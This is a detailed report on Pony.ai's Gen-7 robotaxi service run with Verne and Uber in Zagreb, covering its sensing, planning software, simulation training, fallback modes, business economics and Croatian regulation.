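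Pony.ai says the sensors can detect objects up to 650 metres away. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 47 seconds to cover that distance, but in a city, buildings and parked vans usually block the view at much shorter distances. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Pony.ai debuts new robotaxi system at Auto Shanghai* (2025) gives the same range "even in rain, snow, or fog". That is hard to believe, because the annual report lists a range of only 300 metres for the radars, the best sensors for such weather.

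The car must also determine its exact position. Satellite positioning can be off by several metres, enough to mistake one lane for another. Gen-7 therefore also uses a detailed map and motion sensors that measure acceleration and turning. On an older web page, *Technology*, Pony.ai claims that its cars can locate themselves to the centimetre.

### Computers

Gen-7's main computer contains four Nvidia Orin chips, which together can perform 1,016 trillion operations a second. Three run the main driving system and the fourth runs a separate backup, according to Pony.ai's blog article *The Evolution of Pony.ai’s World Model*. The cars in Zagreb's driverless tests use a Pony.ai controller based on Nvidia's platform, as Sia (2026) reported in *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb*.

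The car makes all its driving decisions on board. During a ride that Verne filmed on 30 March, nine days before the service opened to the public, Pejković explained that the car can drive without an internet connection (Juurikas, 2026, *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*). A car that depended on a remote computer would have trouble whenever it lost its mobile signal.

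### From data to steering and brakes

The software first turns raw data into a set of objects, a step engineers call perception. Neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, detect each object, classify it as, for example, a cyclist or a bus, and track it over time. Engineers add common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians rarely move faster than 10 metres a second, so a "pedestrian" moving at 20 is probably a mistake.

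To follow objects, Gen-7 uses a version of the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with an imperfect measurement. In its simplest form, the method works like this:

new estimate = forecast + *K* × (measurement − forecast)

*K* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the measurement gets. Suppose the system expects an oncoming car to be 40 metres away, but the lidar measures 38. If *K* is 0.75, the new estimate is 38.5 metres. When the measurements are unreliable, *K* is smaller, so one bad reading has less effect. Pony.ai calls its version "learnable", meaning that training adjusts parts of the filter.

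Next, the system predicts several possible paths for every road user and gives each path a probability. An oncoming car might have a 97% chance of staying in its lane and a 3% chance of crossing into the robotaxi's.

The planning software then looks for the best response to each prediction while keeping the car ready for the worst case. This is difficult to balance because a 3% risk of a head-on collision is far too high to ignore, but a car that stopped for every vague risk could not complete a trip across Zagreb.

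Pony.ai also uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another. If a robotaxi and another car reach a junction at the same time, the best move for each depends on what the other does. The company says this method has made its cars roughly ten times safer in heavy traffic, but does not explain in its annual report how it measured this.

Finally, the control software converts the chosen path into steering, acceleration and braking commands and sends them to the car electronically (drive-by-wire).

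Pony.ai has been merging these stages into an end-to-end system, in which one network learns the whole task. In the blog article, the company says that "sensor data maps straight to driving action". The annual report describes more of a mixture, which keeps some strengths of the separate stages and uses mathematical methods to rule out physically impossible movements. The report's description is probably more accurate, because it explains in much more detail how the parts fit together.

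Merging the stages gives engineers fewer rules to write by hand but makes mistakes harder to trace. Pony.ai tries to solve this with an "Intention layer". The software produces a reason along with each action, for example that the car is slowing down because a pedestrian seems about to cross. After a mistake, engineers can check whether the system missed the pedestrian, misjudged the risk or braked badly. This helps only if the recorded reason is the real one. Pony.ai says it trains the reasons and actions together to keep them aligned, but offers no test results showing how well this works.

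### The sudden stop in May

In early May 2026, AFP journalists were riding through Zagreb in a robotaxi when an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane. The robotaxi stopped suddenly, and a calm woman's voice told the passengers, "Sorry, we had to brake." The safety operator did not step in, according to AFP's report in The Star, *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026).

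The companies have not released the car's data from that moment. The table reconstructs what probably happened and gives the basis for each step.

| Stage | What probably happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Lidar and cameras picked up the vehicle, and radar measured its speed | Pony.ai documents what these sensors do |
| Perception | The system classified and tracked the vehicle, then used the map to work out that it was in the wrong lane | Pony.ai documents the tracking; the use of the map is general to such systems |
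| Prediction | A collision became more probable as the vehicle kept coming | Pony.ai documents the use of probabilities; the rest is an inference |
| Planning | The system chose to stop in preference to continuing or swerving | AFP reported the stop; the options considered are an inference |
| Control | The computer commanded the brakes electronically | Pony.ai documents the drive-by-wire system |
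| Message | A voice apologised to the passengers | AFP reported it |

A fast reaction matters a lot in such a case. Suppose the two cars are driving towards each other, each at 40 km/h, and are 60 metres apart when the other one changes lanes. If the robotaxi starts to brake after 0.3 seconds and slows by 7 metres per second every second, it stops within about 12 metres. The other car covers about 21 metres in that time, leaving a gap of 27 metres. A human driver who braked equally hard but took 1.5 seconds to react would stop with almost no gap left. These figures are illustrative, and Gen-7's real reaction time may be different.

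Even a perfect stop does not remove the danger, because the other car is still coming. In this example, its driver has about 2.4 seconds left to brake or steer away. If the other driver does nothing, the robotaxi might avoid the crash by swerving, but it could also hit a cyclist or a tram.

AFP's account is good evidence that the system handled one real, unexpected situation without help. But without the speeds and distances, it is impossible to judge how difficult the situation was or whether an attentive human driver would have done as well.

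### Training in simulation

Pony.ai trains the driving software largely in PonyWorld, a simulated environment it has been developing since 2020. Software that learned by copying human drivers instead would also copy their faults, and a Level 4 car has no driver to correct the few mistakes that remain.

The company therefore relies on reinforcement learning. The software drives through a simulated scene, receives a score for safety, comfort and efficiency, and adjusts itself to score higher. People help define what earns a good score by rating examples of its driving. The simulation can include events too rare or dangerous to stage on a street, such as a child suddenly appearing or an open manhole. Engineers have also created simulated pedestrians in unusual poses, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai's James Peng*.

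Other drivers' reactions are harder to simulate. When the robotaxi starts to change lanes, the driver beside it may make room, speed up or hesitate. Pony.ai acknowledges in the blog article that if the simulated reactions are unrealistic, the software may learn the wrong behaviour and perform worse than if it had copied humans.

Pony.ai estimates that PonyWorld could generate more than ten billion miles of simulated test data a week, at least 100,000 times as much as its earlier road tests. The data would be of little use if the simulated drivers behaved unrealistically.

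In April 2026 the company launched PonyWorld 2.0, which looks for such weaknesses. It compares the software's recorded intentions with what happened and works out whether the fault lay in the action, the intention or the simulation. If the cars drive poorly at certain junctions in low afternoon sun, for example, it can generate a request for the test team to collect more data there. Pony.ai then uses this data to make the simulation more realistic.

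Pony.ai argues that people react differently to self-driving cars than to human drivers, and that only real driving can reveal how. By the same logic, Pony.ai cannot fully predict from its Guangzhou data how people in Zagreb will react. *First driverless robotaxi in Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the Zagreb fleet had driven more than 200,000 autonomous kilometres by September. That distance, about 0.2% of Pony.ai's worldwide total, may be enough to adjust the software to everyday traffic, but it is very little for learning about rare events.

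### Adapting the car to Zagreb

Pony.ai says in the annual report that it has cut the time it needs to enter a new city from six months to half a month. Zagreb took longer. Pejković said during the filmed ride that testing had begun four to five months earlier, which puts the start around November 2025. Paid rides with safety operators began about five months after the first tests, and driverless test rides about ten months after.

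Both claims may be true. Two weeks might be enough to adapt the software to another Chinese city, where the signs and rules are familiar. In Zagreb, the companies had to prepare Pony.ai's first commercial service in Europe, and some of the time probably went into permits, the app and staff training. Five months is still the more realistic guide for a launch in another European country.

Part of the work was making the high-definition maps the cars use. Pony.ai says its newer software could reduce its dependence on maps, which would make expansion cheaper. The Zagreb service still needs them, and someone has to update them when the city moves a lane or digs up a street.

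The companies also had to rework parts of the system for European traffic rules. Pejković said, for example, that the cars may turn right at a red light in China and the United States but not in Zagreb.

Much less information is available about trams, although Verne says its map includes every tram track. A tram cannot swerve and needs a long distance to stop. At stops without a platform, passengers may step straight into the road. The car can locate the tracks from the map, but its software still has to predict what the tram and its passengers will do. Pony.ai and Verne do not appear to have explained how they trained or tested the software for this.

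In a smaller error during the filmed ride, the car slowed to 40 km/h when it should have slowed only to 70, and the safety operator reported the mistake. "Things like this take a very long time to fix," Pejković said.

Juurikas says the car handled the rest of the trip without problems and left extra room for a cyclist at a junction. The film is weak evidence of how the cars normally drive because Verne made it to promote its service, though the company, to its credit, left the mistake in.

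Verne has been expanding the operating area gradually. Pejković told AFP that Verne adds a zone only after "detailed validation" and once the system is reliable there. By September the area had grown to more than 100 square kilometres, according to Alvarez.

### When something fails

The annual report describes three modes of operation:

- In normal operation, the main system drives.
- In "degraded safe mode", a backup system drives the car to a safe place.
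- In "minimal risk condition mode", the car at least stops in its lane without a collision.

The second and third modes use sensors and computers that are physically separate from the main system. If the main computer fails, for example, the fourth Orin chip can take over and look for a suitable place to stop. On a motorway, the car may have to find an exit first. If the fault is too serious for this, the car stops where it is.

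The backup is probably much less capable than the main system. If the four chips are equally powerful, it has a quarter of the total computing power. This should be enough for a short, cautious drive, but not necessarily for normal service. Verdict's *Pony.ai files patent for automated vehicle safety response measures* describes a similar arrangement, in which a second computer keeps the car safe for a limited time and brings it to a stop.

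Stopping in a traffic lane is a poor last resort because another vehicle may hit the car from behind, but it is safer than letting the car move uncontrolled. Pony.ai acknowledges the risk of stopping in a lane on its web page *Our Technology*, where it says its cars should continue to a safe place after a failure.

The steering, brakes and power supply also have backups. Pony.ai says the car has more than 20 kinds of backup in total and over 1,000 monitoring functions. The main and backup systems use different algorithms and check each other's planned paths, to make it less likely that both fail at once.

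Monitoring can itself cause problems. In 2022, Pony.ai recalled earlier driving software from three vehicles in the United States because it could shut down while a car was moving, according to the American road-safety regulator NHTSA (2022). The software's diagnostic check had mistaken tiny rounding errors for a fault. Pony.ai corrected the software in all three vehicles. The recall is a good reason to ask how often Gen-7's monitors raise false alarms, though it is not evidence of a fault in Gen-7, which came out three years later. The companies do not seem to have said how often the Zagreb cars have used either emergency mode.

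### What a remote operator can do

Matanović reported that Verne's staff are the remote operators in the driverless tests. Pejković said in March that a car would contact the operator when it could not determine what to do, and the operator would choose an answer such as "yes, you can pass".

If a delivery van blocked the lane and the robotaxi had to cross a solid line to pass it, the car could stop and ask an operator for help. The operator could confirm that it may pass, but the car would still have to watch for oncoming traffic and choose when to go. Operators can also suggest another route or tell the car to pull over. Pony.ai says they intervene only in unusual situations, such as a temporary road closure or severe congestion.

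Pony.ai does not let remote operators steer or brake, and says this makes its cars less vulnerable to hackers. Tesla, by contrast, can drive its cars remotely at low speed, according to Juurikas. That might help move a stuck car, but it requires a fast and reliable connection. One Pony.ai operator can supervise several cars at once, which reduces labour costs. The number of cars per operator in Zagreb is not public.

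### The passenger's side

The car arrives with its doors locked. A loudspeaker message in Croatian tells people outside to unlock the car with the Verne app if it is theirs. After getting in, passengers fasten their seatbelts and press a button on the rear touchscreen to start the ride, as Simmonds reported in May.

The screen works in Croatian or English and displays the vehicles and surroundings the system has detected. Passengers can use it to adjust the air conditioning or call Verne's support staff, and they can press another button to request that the car pull over. At the end of the ride, the screen shows the view from the right-hand camera so they can check that it is safe to get out. In late March, the left rear door remained locked as a safety measure.

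The driverless test cars have an altered cabin, where passengers control the ride from a touchscreen console and can charge their devices. The loss of the front passenger seat probably matters little, since the service allowed only two passengers per ride when it opened.

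## Who does what, and what a ride costs

Verne owns the robotaxis in Zagreb and runs the service, Pony.ai supplies the system that drives them, and Uber brings in passengers. At launch, a ride cost a flat €1.99, newmobility.news reported. That is far too little to pay for a safety operator, let alone the car, so the service loses money at that price. The companies have not published how they share the losses or would share any profit.

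### One ride from booking to charging

A customer who books in Verne's app deals directly with the company that owns the car. Uber customers who get a robotaxi do not need Verne's app. Uber's app gives them details of the car and explains how to start and end the ride, according to The Next Web's *Uber’s first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*.

Software then assigns a car. The same robotaxis serve both apps, so a car on its way to an Uber customer cannot pick up a Verne customer. With only about ten cars, this could easily matter at busy times, but it is not public whose software decides which request comes first.

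Gen-7 drives to the pick-up point and then to the destination. Verne runs the service in Zagreb, so it presumably employs the safety operators, just as it employs the remote operators in the driverless tests.

The app charges the customer at the end of the ride. Uber generally takes a cut of each robotaxi ride it arranges, and Verne and Pony.ai have to divide the rest under their own agreement. Verne maintains the fleet, which should include cleaning and recharging the cars between rides.

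Verne also handles the regulatory approvals, as The Next Web reported in March. The test cars that month still had "Project 3 Mobility" written on the side, and Juurikas suspected this was the company's official name. Some permits may therefore be in Verne's old name.

A passenger with a complaint may have to deal with two companies. Uber is responsible for the "rider experience" in its own app, so a customer who booked there would probably go to Uber about a wrong charge, but the button on the car's screen calls Verne's support staff. Legal liability after a crash depends on Croatian law and the companies' contracts.

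Several important terms of the partnership are secret:

- how the companies divide the fares
- what Verne paid for the cars, and what it pays to use Gen-7
- how much Uber has invested in Verne, and what share of the company it received

The date of Uber's investment is unclear. Newmobility.news wrote of a "strategic stake" before rides were available in Uber's app, although the companies had announced only that Uber intended to invest. By October, Pejković counted Uber as an existing investor, so the deal has probably gone through.

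### The joint-deployment model

Pony.ai calls this division of work between a technology supplier, a ride-hailing platform and a local fleet company its "joint-deployment model". The ride-hailing platform supports booking, payment and customer service, according to *Pony.ai Reports Record Growth in Paid Robotaxi Services*. In Zagreb, Verne also has its own small platform.

Pony.ai benefits mainly because other companies pay for the cars. It hopes to bring the cost of a complete robotaxi in China below 230,000 yuan, or about $34,000. Even at that price, 1,000 cars would cost about $34 million, nearly twice Pony.ai's total capital spending in the third quarter of 2026.

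Pony.ai can also keep earning money after delivering a car. Its finance chief, Leo Wang, said the company receives either a share of the income or a licence fee, according to *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news site 每经网. Wang expects this recurring income to have a higher profit margin.

The model suits Uber, which can offer robotaxis without buying or maintaining them. Verne gets a working robotaxi years before it could have finished its own. Juurikas said Uber's customers would also bring more work to Verne's fleet-management hubs, and later to its two-seaters if it ever builds them.

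Whoever owns the cars takes on a large risk. If too few people book rides, Verne still has to insure and maintain the fleet while the cars lose value. A newer model could also make them outdated before they have earned back their price.

Pony.ai cannot ignore that risk for long, because a partner that loses money is unlikely to order more cars. In the first nine months of 2026, its income from products grew by 124.5%, against 66% for services. 虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026), an analysis on another Chinese business site, attributed the difference mainly to deliveries of robotaxis to partners. It argued that Pony.ai still had to prove that licence fees and shares of the fares would grow after those deliveries. Pony.ai benefits once from selling Verne a car, but its business model works as intended only if Verne can make money with that car.

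### Where their interests conflict

Verne and Uber compete for the same bookings. When a customer books through Verne's own app, Verne pays no platform fee and has a direct relationship with that customer. But Uber already has many users in Zagreb, and Verne would need a lot of time and money to build a comparable customer base. People also have less reason to install Verne's app if Uber's succeeds in filling the cars.

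Verne could try to attract customers with lower fares in its own app. It is not known whether its contract with Uber allows this.

Pony.ai and Uber also do business without Verne. James Peng said in Pony.ai's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that Uber and its rival Bolt took part in Pony.ai's Hong Kong share sale in November 2025. Pony.ai and Uber have since agreed to deploy more than 2,000 robotaxis in Europe. Pony.ai says the partners can differ between markets, so Verne's role in Zagreb does not guarantee it a role elsewhere.

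Verne is in a weak position to negotiate better terms, because it would find it much harder to replace Uber or Pony.ai than they would to replace Verne. Its best protection is its experience with European approvals, but that will matter less once Pony.ai and Uber have gone through the process in several countries.

The safety operators create a subtler conflict. If Verne pays them, every month of delay in removing them costs it money, although the delay may depend mostly on Pony.ai's technology and the authorities. Pony.ai would have some incentive to move quickly if it received a share of the fares, but less if it received a fixed licence fee, at least until Verne stopped buying cars. In either case, commercial pressure is a poor reason to remove the operators before the system is safe enough.

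Verne hopes to build its own two-seater, which could eventually cause trouble too, because it would compete with the Arcfox for places in Verne's fleet. Pony.ai might not mind if the two-seater used its driving system, but if Verne chose another supplier, Pony.ai would have helped a future competitor.

### Can a robotaxi cover its own costs?

Pony.ai says its Gen-7 cars have broken even on unit economics in Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The table shows revenue after discounts and refunds.

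| Place and period | Rides per car per day | Revenue per car per day | Revenue per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, two weeks to 23 November 2025 | 23 | 299 yuan | 13.0 yuan |
| Shenzhen, February 2026 | 23 | 338 yuan | 14.7 yuan |
| Shenzhen, record day, 22 March 2026 | 25 | 394 yuan | 15.8 yuan |

At about eight yuan to the euro, the cars earned roughly €37 a day in Guangzhou and €42 in Shenzhen. Divided by the number of rides, that is less than €2 a ride. The Guangzhou figures come from the 2025 earnings call, and the February figures come from *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. Pony.ai published the record in *PONY AI Inc. Scales with 160% Robotaxi Revenues Growth YoY* (2026).

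Pony.ai counts two main costs. One is depreciation, the value a car loses as it ages, which the company spreads over six years. The other is operating the car, which includes charging, maintenance, insurance, parking, mobile data, remote operators and support staff on the ground.

Pony.ai cut the cost of parts for the driving system by 70% compared with the previous generation, and by a further 20% for cars made in 2026. Its target price for the 2027 model in China is 230,000 yuan, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). Spread over six years, that would be about 105 yuan a day, around a third of what a car earned daily in Guangzhou. Today's cars probably cost more, and an imported car in Zagreb could cost more still.

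In November 2025, Pony.ai said it was on track to have one remote operator for every 30 cars by the end of the year. Three months later, in an announcement about Shenzhen, it mentioned a "streamlined" ratio but gave no number, so it is unclear whether the company met this target.

Pony.ai's insurance premium per Gen-7 car also fell by 19% at renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver, according to its Hong Kong results for the third quarter of 2026, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). This is an encouraging sign about safety because insurers lose money if they underestimate the risk, although a larger fleet may also have helped Pony.ai negotiate a better price.

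The break-even claim is plausible, but it rests on short periods that Pony.ai chose. The two weeks in Guangzhou came right after the Gen-7 launch, when many people may have wanted to try the new cars. February included the Chinese New Year holiday, when cars in Shenzhen averaged 26 paid rides a day. For most of 2025, Pony.ai's cars in China averaged 15. Many of those were older models, but the difference shows how much breaking even depends on demand. The latest quarterly results do not include a new figure for revenue per car.

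Wang has acknowledged that the calculation also excludes fixed costs, according to GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US): The profitability behind Robotaxi starting to make a profit* (2026). According to 虎嗅网, the excluded costs include research at headquarters, starting in new cities and expansion abroad.

These costs are much larger than the fares. Pony.ai spent $60.1 million on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, or about $236 per day for each of the 2,768 robotaxis it had at the end of September. A car in Shenzhen earned about $50 a day in February. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the research also benefits Pony.ai's trucks and future robotaxis, but it explains how the cars can break even while the company loses money.

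Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose 165% from a year earlier to $17.8 million, about 40% of its total revenue of $44.6 million. Revenue from passenger fares grew almost 400%. The company still had an operating loss of $68.7 million, down slightly from $69.7 million a year earlier. It had about $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets, so it can afford such losses for several more years.

A much larger fleet would help by spreading the research costs over more cars. An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026) puts Pony.ai's break-even point at 40,000 to 50,000 cars. That figure needs confirmation from a better source, but if it is roughly right, the company would need at least 14 times as many cars as it had in September.

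Pony.ai has a commercial reason to publicise break-even. Peng said on the 2025 call that breaking even would attract partners who would pay for the fleet. Companies such as Verne are therefore part of the intended audience, and should ask for the full costs before relying on the claim.

### What it might cost in Zagreb

Verne has not published what it costs to run its cars, so the following calculation uses assumptions:

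- Each car makes 23 rides a day, as in Guangzhou and Shenzhen.
- Verne keeps the whole fare of €1.99.
- One safety operator is in the car for the full 14 hours of daily service.
- The operator costs Verne €12 an hour, including taxes and contributions.
- Everything else, including depreciation, charging, cleaning and insurance, costs €60 per car per day.

The last two figures are guesses. The €60 is higher than the roughly €37 a day that covers all of a car's costs in Guangzhou, because wages, insurance and the imported car probably cost more in Zagreb.

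The car would then earn €45.77 a day. The safety operator would cost €168 a day and the other costs would be €60, so Verne would lose about €182 per car per day.

Without safety operators, Verne would still need someone to supervise the cars remotely. If that person also costs €12 an hour, the results are:

| Arrangement | Daily cost per car | Fare needed at 23 rides a day | Rides needed per day at €1.99 |
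|---|---|---|---|
| Safety operator in the car | €228.00 | €9.91 | 115 |
| Driverless, one remote operator for 10 cars | €76.80 | €3.34 | 39 |
| Driverless, one remote operator for 30 cars | €65.60 | €2.85 | 33 |

With a safety operator, the car would have to start one of its 115 rides about every seven minutes, which is impossible because it also has to drive to each pick-up point. Lower wages would not solve this, since even at €8 an hour the car would need 57 rides a day just to cover the operator. The launch fare therefore makes sense as a way to attract riders, but it is too low to sustain the service.

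Without the operator, the same car could break even at a fare of about €3. If Uber and Pony.ai took 30% of the fare between them, for example, it would have to be between €4 and €5 before sales tax.

The assumption of 23 rides is also very generous for Zagreb. The service completed "several thousand" rides from its launch to the end of October, according to the third-quarter results. If that means fewer than 10,000, and about ten cars were in service throughout, each car averaged at most about five rides a day. At that rate, a driverless service with one remote operator for every ten cars would have to charge more than €15 a ride to break even.

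Some of this low use is probably deliberate. Verne was still testing the cars and adding new areas, and Uber's customers could not book them until August. But removing the safety operator would solve only part of the problem, because Verne also needs many more passengers per car and probably a higher fare.

Pony.ai said in its third-quarter results that it was concentrating on markets with high fares, and named London and Manchester among the European cities it was preparing to enter. Zagreb may be more valuable to the company as proof that its cars can work in Europe than as a source of profit.

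### Jobs

Ten cars running 14 hours a day need 980 hours of safety operators' time a week, or about 25 full-time jobs before counting holidays and sick leave. This estimate is based on the service hours, not on Verne's actual number of employees.

Most of these jobs would disappear if the service became driverless. The 30 cars that Verne plans for 2027 would need the equivalent of about 74 full-time safety operators over the same hours, but two or three people could cover the shifts if one remote operator at a time oversaw the whole fleet. Verne would still need staff to clean, charge and repair the cars, and a larger fleet would create more of this work. But the savings that make a €3 fare possible come mainly from employing fewer people per car.

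Up to 400 jobs promised at the factory in Lučko depend on Verne producing its two-seater. More robotaxi rides in Zagreb will not create jobs at the factory as long as Verne buys its cars from China. In March 2026, The Next Web still expected the factory to begin operating that year.

Uber's drivers now compete with the robotaxis inside the same app, because both can receive UberX and Comfort requests. A fleet of ten cars is too small to take much work from them, but a fleet of thousands could. Uber says it expects human drivers and self-driving cars to coexist for the foreseeable future, with many trips still requiring a human driver. That is credible for trips outside the operating area or late at night, but it would not necessarily protect drivers' incomes, because Uber could keep its drivers and still give them fewer rides.

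The fare also matters to human drivers, who cannot make a living carrying passengers across the city for €1.99 while paying for a car, fuel and insurance. Investors' money helps the robotaxis compete at that price. If the robotaxis become driverless and busy enough, they could undercut human drivers without that money.

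## What Croatian and EU law allow

Croatian law has allowed paid driverless taxis since about the end of 2024, but only for companies with a special licence from the transport ministry. The licence depends partly on the city's approval, and in December 2026 Zagreb was still preparing the rules for granting it. Verne's paid rides with safety operators therefore probably run under ordinary taxi law. The driverless rides since September reportedly run under rules for testing prototypes.

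### The traffic rules

In late 2024, Croatia amended its Road Traffic Safety Act to cover how driverless cars may use the roads and its Road Transport Act to cover who may carry paying passengers in them.

The first act already exempted such cars from the rule that a driver must sit in the driver's seat. It set no other conditions for testing them or using them in traffic, according to the Croatian government's final bill of 14 November 2024 (Vlada Republike Hrvatske, *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa*, 2024). The amendments appeared in the Official Gazette as number 145/24, which the interior ministry cites in its rules on roadside inspections (Ministarstvo unutarnjih poslova, *Pravilnik o dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim pregledima vozila na cesti*, 2025). Parliament can still change a final bill before passing it, so a court would follow the Gazette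 text if the two differed.

Under the final bill, a "fully automated vehicle" is a motor vehicle designed and built to move without any supervision by a driver. An "automated vehicle" can drive itself for a time, but a driver may still have to step in. A fully automated vehicle's driving system only has to work within a specific operating area, so a Level 4 car qualifies and Level 5 is not required.

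The bill also defines two kinds of operator, neither of whom drives. An in-vehicle operator may:

- switch the driving system on or off, or restart it
- order it to bring the car to a safe stop
- approve a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is stationary
- after a safe stop, have the system move the car to a suitable place nearby at no more than 6 km/h
- choose or change the route and the stops
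- help passengers in an emergency

A remote operator may do the same from outside the car, if it is safe. This is close to what Pony.ai says its remote operators do. Unlike the in-vehicle operators in the bill, the safety operators in Zagreb can take the wheel and drive.

Both kinds of operator need a driving licence and a special qualification. They may work only while in Croatia, so Pony.ai could not legally supervise the Zagreb cars from a control room in China.

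Operators do not normally drive, but the inspection rules require an operator to control the car on the inspector's instructions during an inspection. The inspection cannot go ahead if manual control is impossible. This is no problem for the Arcfox, but Verne's two-seater has no steering wheel, so it would need another way for an operator to control it.

A 2024 draft of further technical rules, e-Savjetovanja's *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila*, would require a driverless car to stop safely if it lost its data connection for more than 60 seconds. Pejković has said that Verne's cars can drive without the internet, but if the ministry adopted the draft unchanged, they could legally do so for only a minute without a safety operator. Driverless cars would also have to recognise police officers and other officials and follow their instructions, and their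 software would have to protect passengers and other road users equally.

### Operating areas, data and fines

Local authorities decide where fully automated vehicles may drive, with the interior ministry's prior consent. They can also choose where the cars stop for passengers. A car that leaves its approved area also needs the transport ministry's approval. The owner must be a company, and the car must be registered in Croatia for public transport, so a private person cannot use a driverless car for family trips.

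The owner must keep driving data for 30 days whenever an operator intervenes, the car goes into its safe-stop state, a crash or other danger to traffic occurs, or the car changes lanes or turns unexpectedly. The owner or manufacturer must give the data to the interior ministry and other supervisory bodies on request.

Cameras must record the car's driving continuously, but the system saves the recording only if something triggers the event data recorder, a device that captures the moments around a crash. The owner must then keep the video for 90 days. If data or video is evidence in legal proceedings, the owner must keep it until the proceedings end.

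| Breach | Who pays | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving outside the approved area | Owner | €10,000–132,000, and temporary seizure of the car for a repeat offence |
| Missing "fully automated vehicle" markings | Owner | €5,000–15,000 |
| Letting an unqualified or banned operator work | Owner | €5,000–15,000 |
| Working as an operator while unqualified or banned | Operator | €1,000–5,000 |
| Failing to store or hand over driving data | Owner | €10,000–50,000 |
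| Failing to keep driving data for 30 days | Owner | €50,000–132,000 |
| Failing to keep video for 90 days | Owner | €132,000 |
| Deliberately obstructing a fully automated vehicle | Other road user | €1,000–5,000 |

The ban on obstruction applies to people who deliberately force the car to do something it otherwise would not, such as an unnecessary emergency stop. The word "deliberately" was missing from the first version of the bill, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa na cestama* (2024). Under that wording, a careless cyclist who made a robotaxi brake might have faced a fine of at least €1,000.

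Between October and November, the government also extended the time limit for video from 30 days to 90 and replaced a flat fine of €132,000 for failing to keep driving data with the range in the table.

Thirty days is still short for the driving data. If a cyclist spends a month in hospital before finding a lawyer, the owner could legally have deleted the data by then, unless proceedings have already begun. During the parliamentary debate, the MP Ivan Račan raised a different concern, that it was unclear how the data would be protected from misuse. The government replied that EU rules determine how much data the cars store and for how long, and that data protection law covers personal information.

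The interior ministry has the strongest power. If a driverless car causes an incident that seriously endangers safety, and no operator intervened, the ministry must ban that type of vehicle until the faults are fixed. The company can challenge the ban in court but cannot appeal to a higher authority first. Verne's cars are all Arcfox Alpha T5s with the same driving system, so one such incident could stop all its driverless rides.

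### The licence for driverless taxis

The companion change to Croatia's transport act created a category called automated road passenger transport, according to Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o prijevozu* (2024). A company in this category carries one passenger or a group travelling together, so strangers who book separately could not share a car. The vehicle is fully automated and operates within a set area. The passenger orders and pays through an app that shows the maximum price and planned route in advance.

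The company needs a licence from the transport ministry. Most of the conditions are ordinary ones for a transport business, such as a good reputation, sound finances and no unpaid taxes. The company must also own at least one registered vehicle of this kind and have enough operators. Three further conditions are harder to meet:

- the local authority's approval for fully automated vehicles
- a certificate that the vehicle meets the rules on vehicle approval
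- a favourable report from the transport ministry after it has tested the service in real conditions

Licensed robotaxis may stop for passengers at taxi ranks and public transport stops. They may also drive in lanes reserved for public transport, which could make them much faster than private cars in rush hour. But they may pick up and drop off passengers only within the area named in their licence.

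A separate ordinance, *Pravilnik o posebnim uvjetima za vozila kojima se obavlja javni cestovni prijevoz* (Narodne novine, 2018), describes the ministry's test. Its rules on driverless cars date from the end of 2024. A commission of two people from the transport ministry, one from the interior ministry and one from the road operator examines a sample vehicle. A representative of the manufacturer must attend. If the sample fails, the company cannot use any vehicle from that series for public transport.

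The commission checks that people can order and pay for rides, that the car chooses safe places to stop, and that remote operators have a good connection and proper training. It also checks how the company deals with incidents, works with the emergency services, maintains the cars and protects them from hackers. These checks do not include a general test of how well the car drives, so whoever approves the vehicle makes most of that judgement.

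The ordinance requires at least one remote operator for every ten cars on the road. This rule appears in the article about testing, so it may apply only during the test. If it applies all the time, Verne's planned 30 cars would need three remote operators on duty at once, which is about seven full-time jobs at 14 hours of service a day. Under the same reading, Pony.ai's target of one operator for 30 cars would be illegal in Croatia.

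### What the Zagreb rides run under

Verne and the Croatian authorities do not appear to have said publicly which permit covers the paid rides that began in April. It is very unlikely to be the new licence, which depends on a rule change that Zagreb had not yet adopted as of December, according to Antunović.

The most plausible alternative is that the service operates under ordinary taxi law. A licensed person sits at the controls and can drive the car, and Uber sends the robotaxis to customers who have requested an ordinary ride. Legally, the safety operator may be a taxi driver who lets the car do most of the driving.

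One difficulty with this explanation is that the definition of a fully automated vehicle depends on what the car was designed to do, and Pony.ai designed Gen-7 to drive without supervision. Read strictly, the law would require an approved operating area even with a safety operator on board. The authorities may take a more practical view and treat the Arcfox as a car with a driver as long as somebody has to be ready to take over.

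A June 2026 bill from the Croatian parliament (Hrvatski sabor, 2026) would require local authorities to issue a permit for each taxi and publish all the permits. If the bill becomes law, Zagreb's published permits could show that Verne's cars are taxis.

Alvarez reported that the September rides run under Croatia's rules for testing autonomous vehicle prototypes on public roads. The 2024 amendments let companies test prototypes with portable number plates, but according to the government's explanation of the bill, only on roads where the road operator has approved it. Companies need the transport ministry's consent to go further. These rules suit a service that began on a single route to the airport.

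The prototype rules do not replace the passenger licence. But the definition of automated passenger transport includes a fare, so a company that carries invited guests for free probably does not need that licence. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, wrote that passengers book the test rides through Uber's app. Invited guests could book this way too, and their rides would be commercial only if they paid.

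Verne plans to open the driverless service to its own employees first, which fits this reading because the company can gain experience with them while it waits for permission to charge the public.

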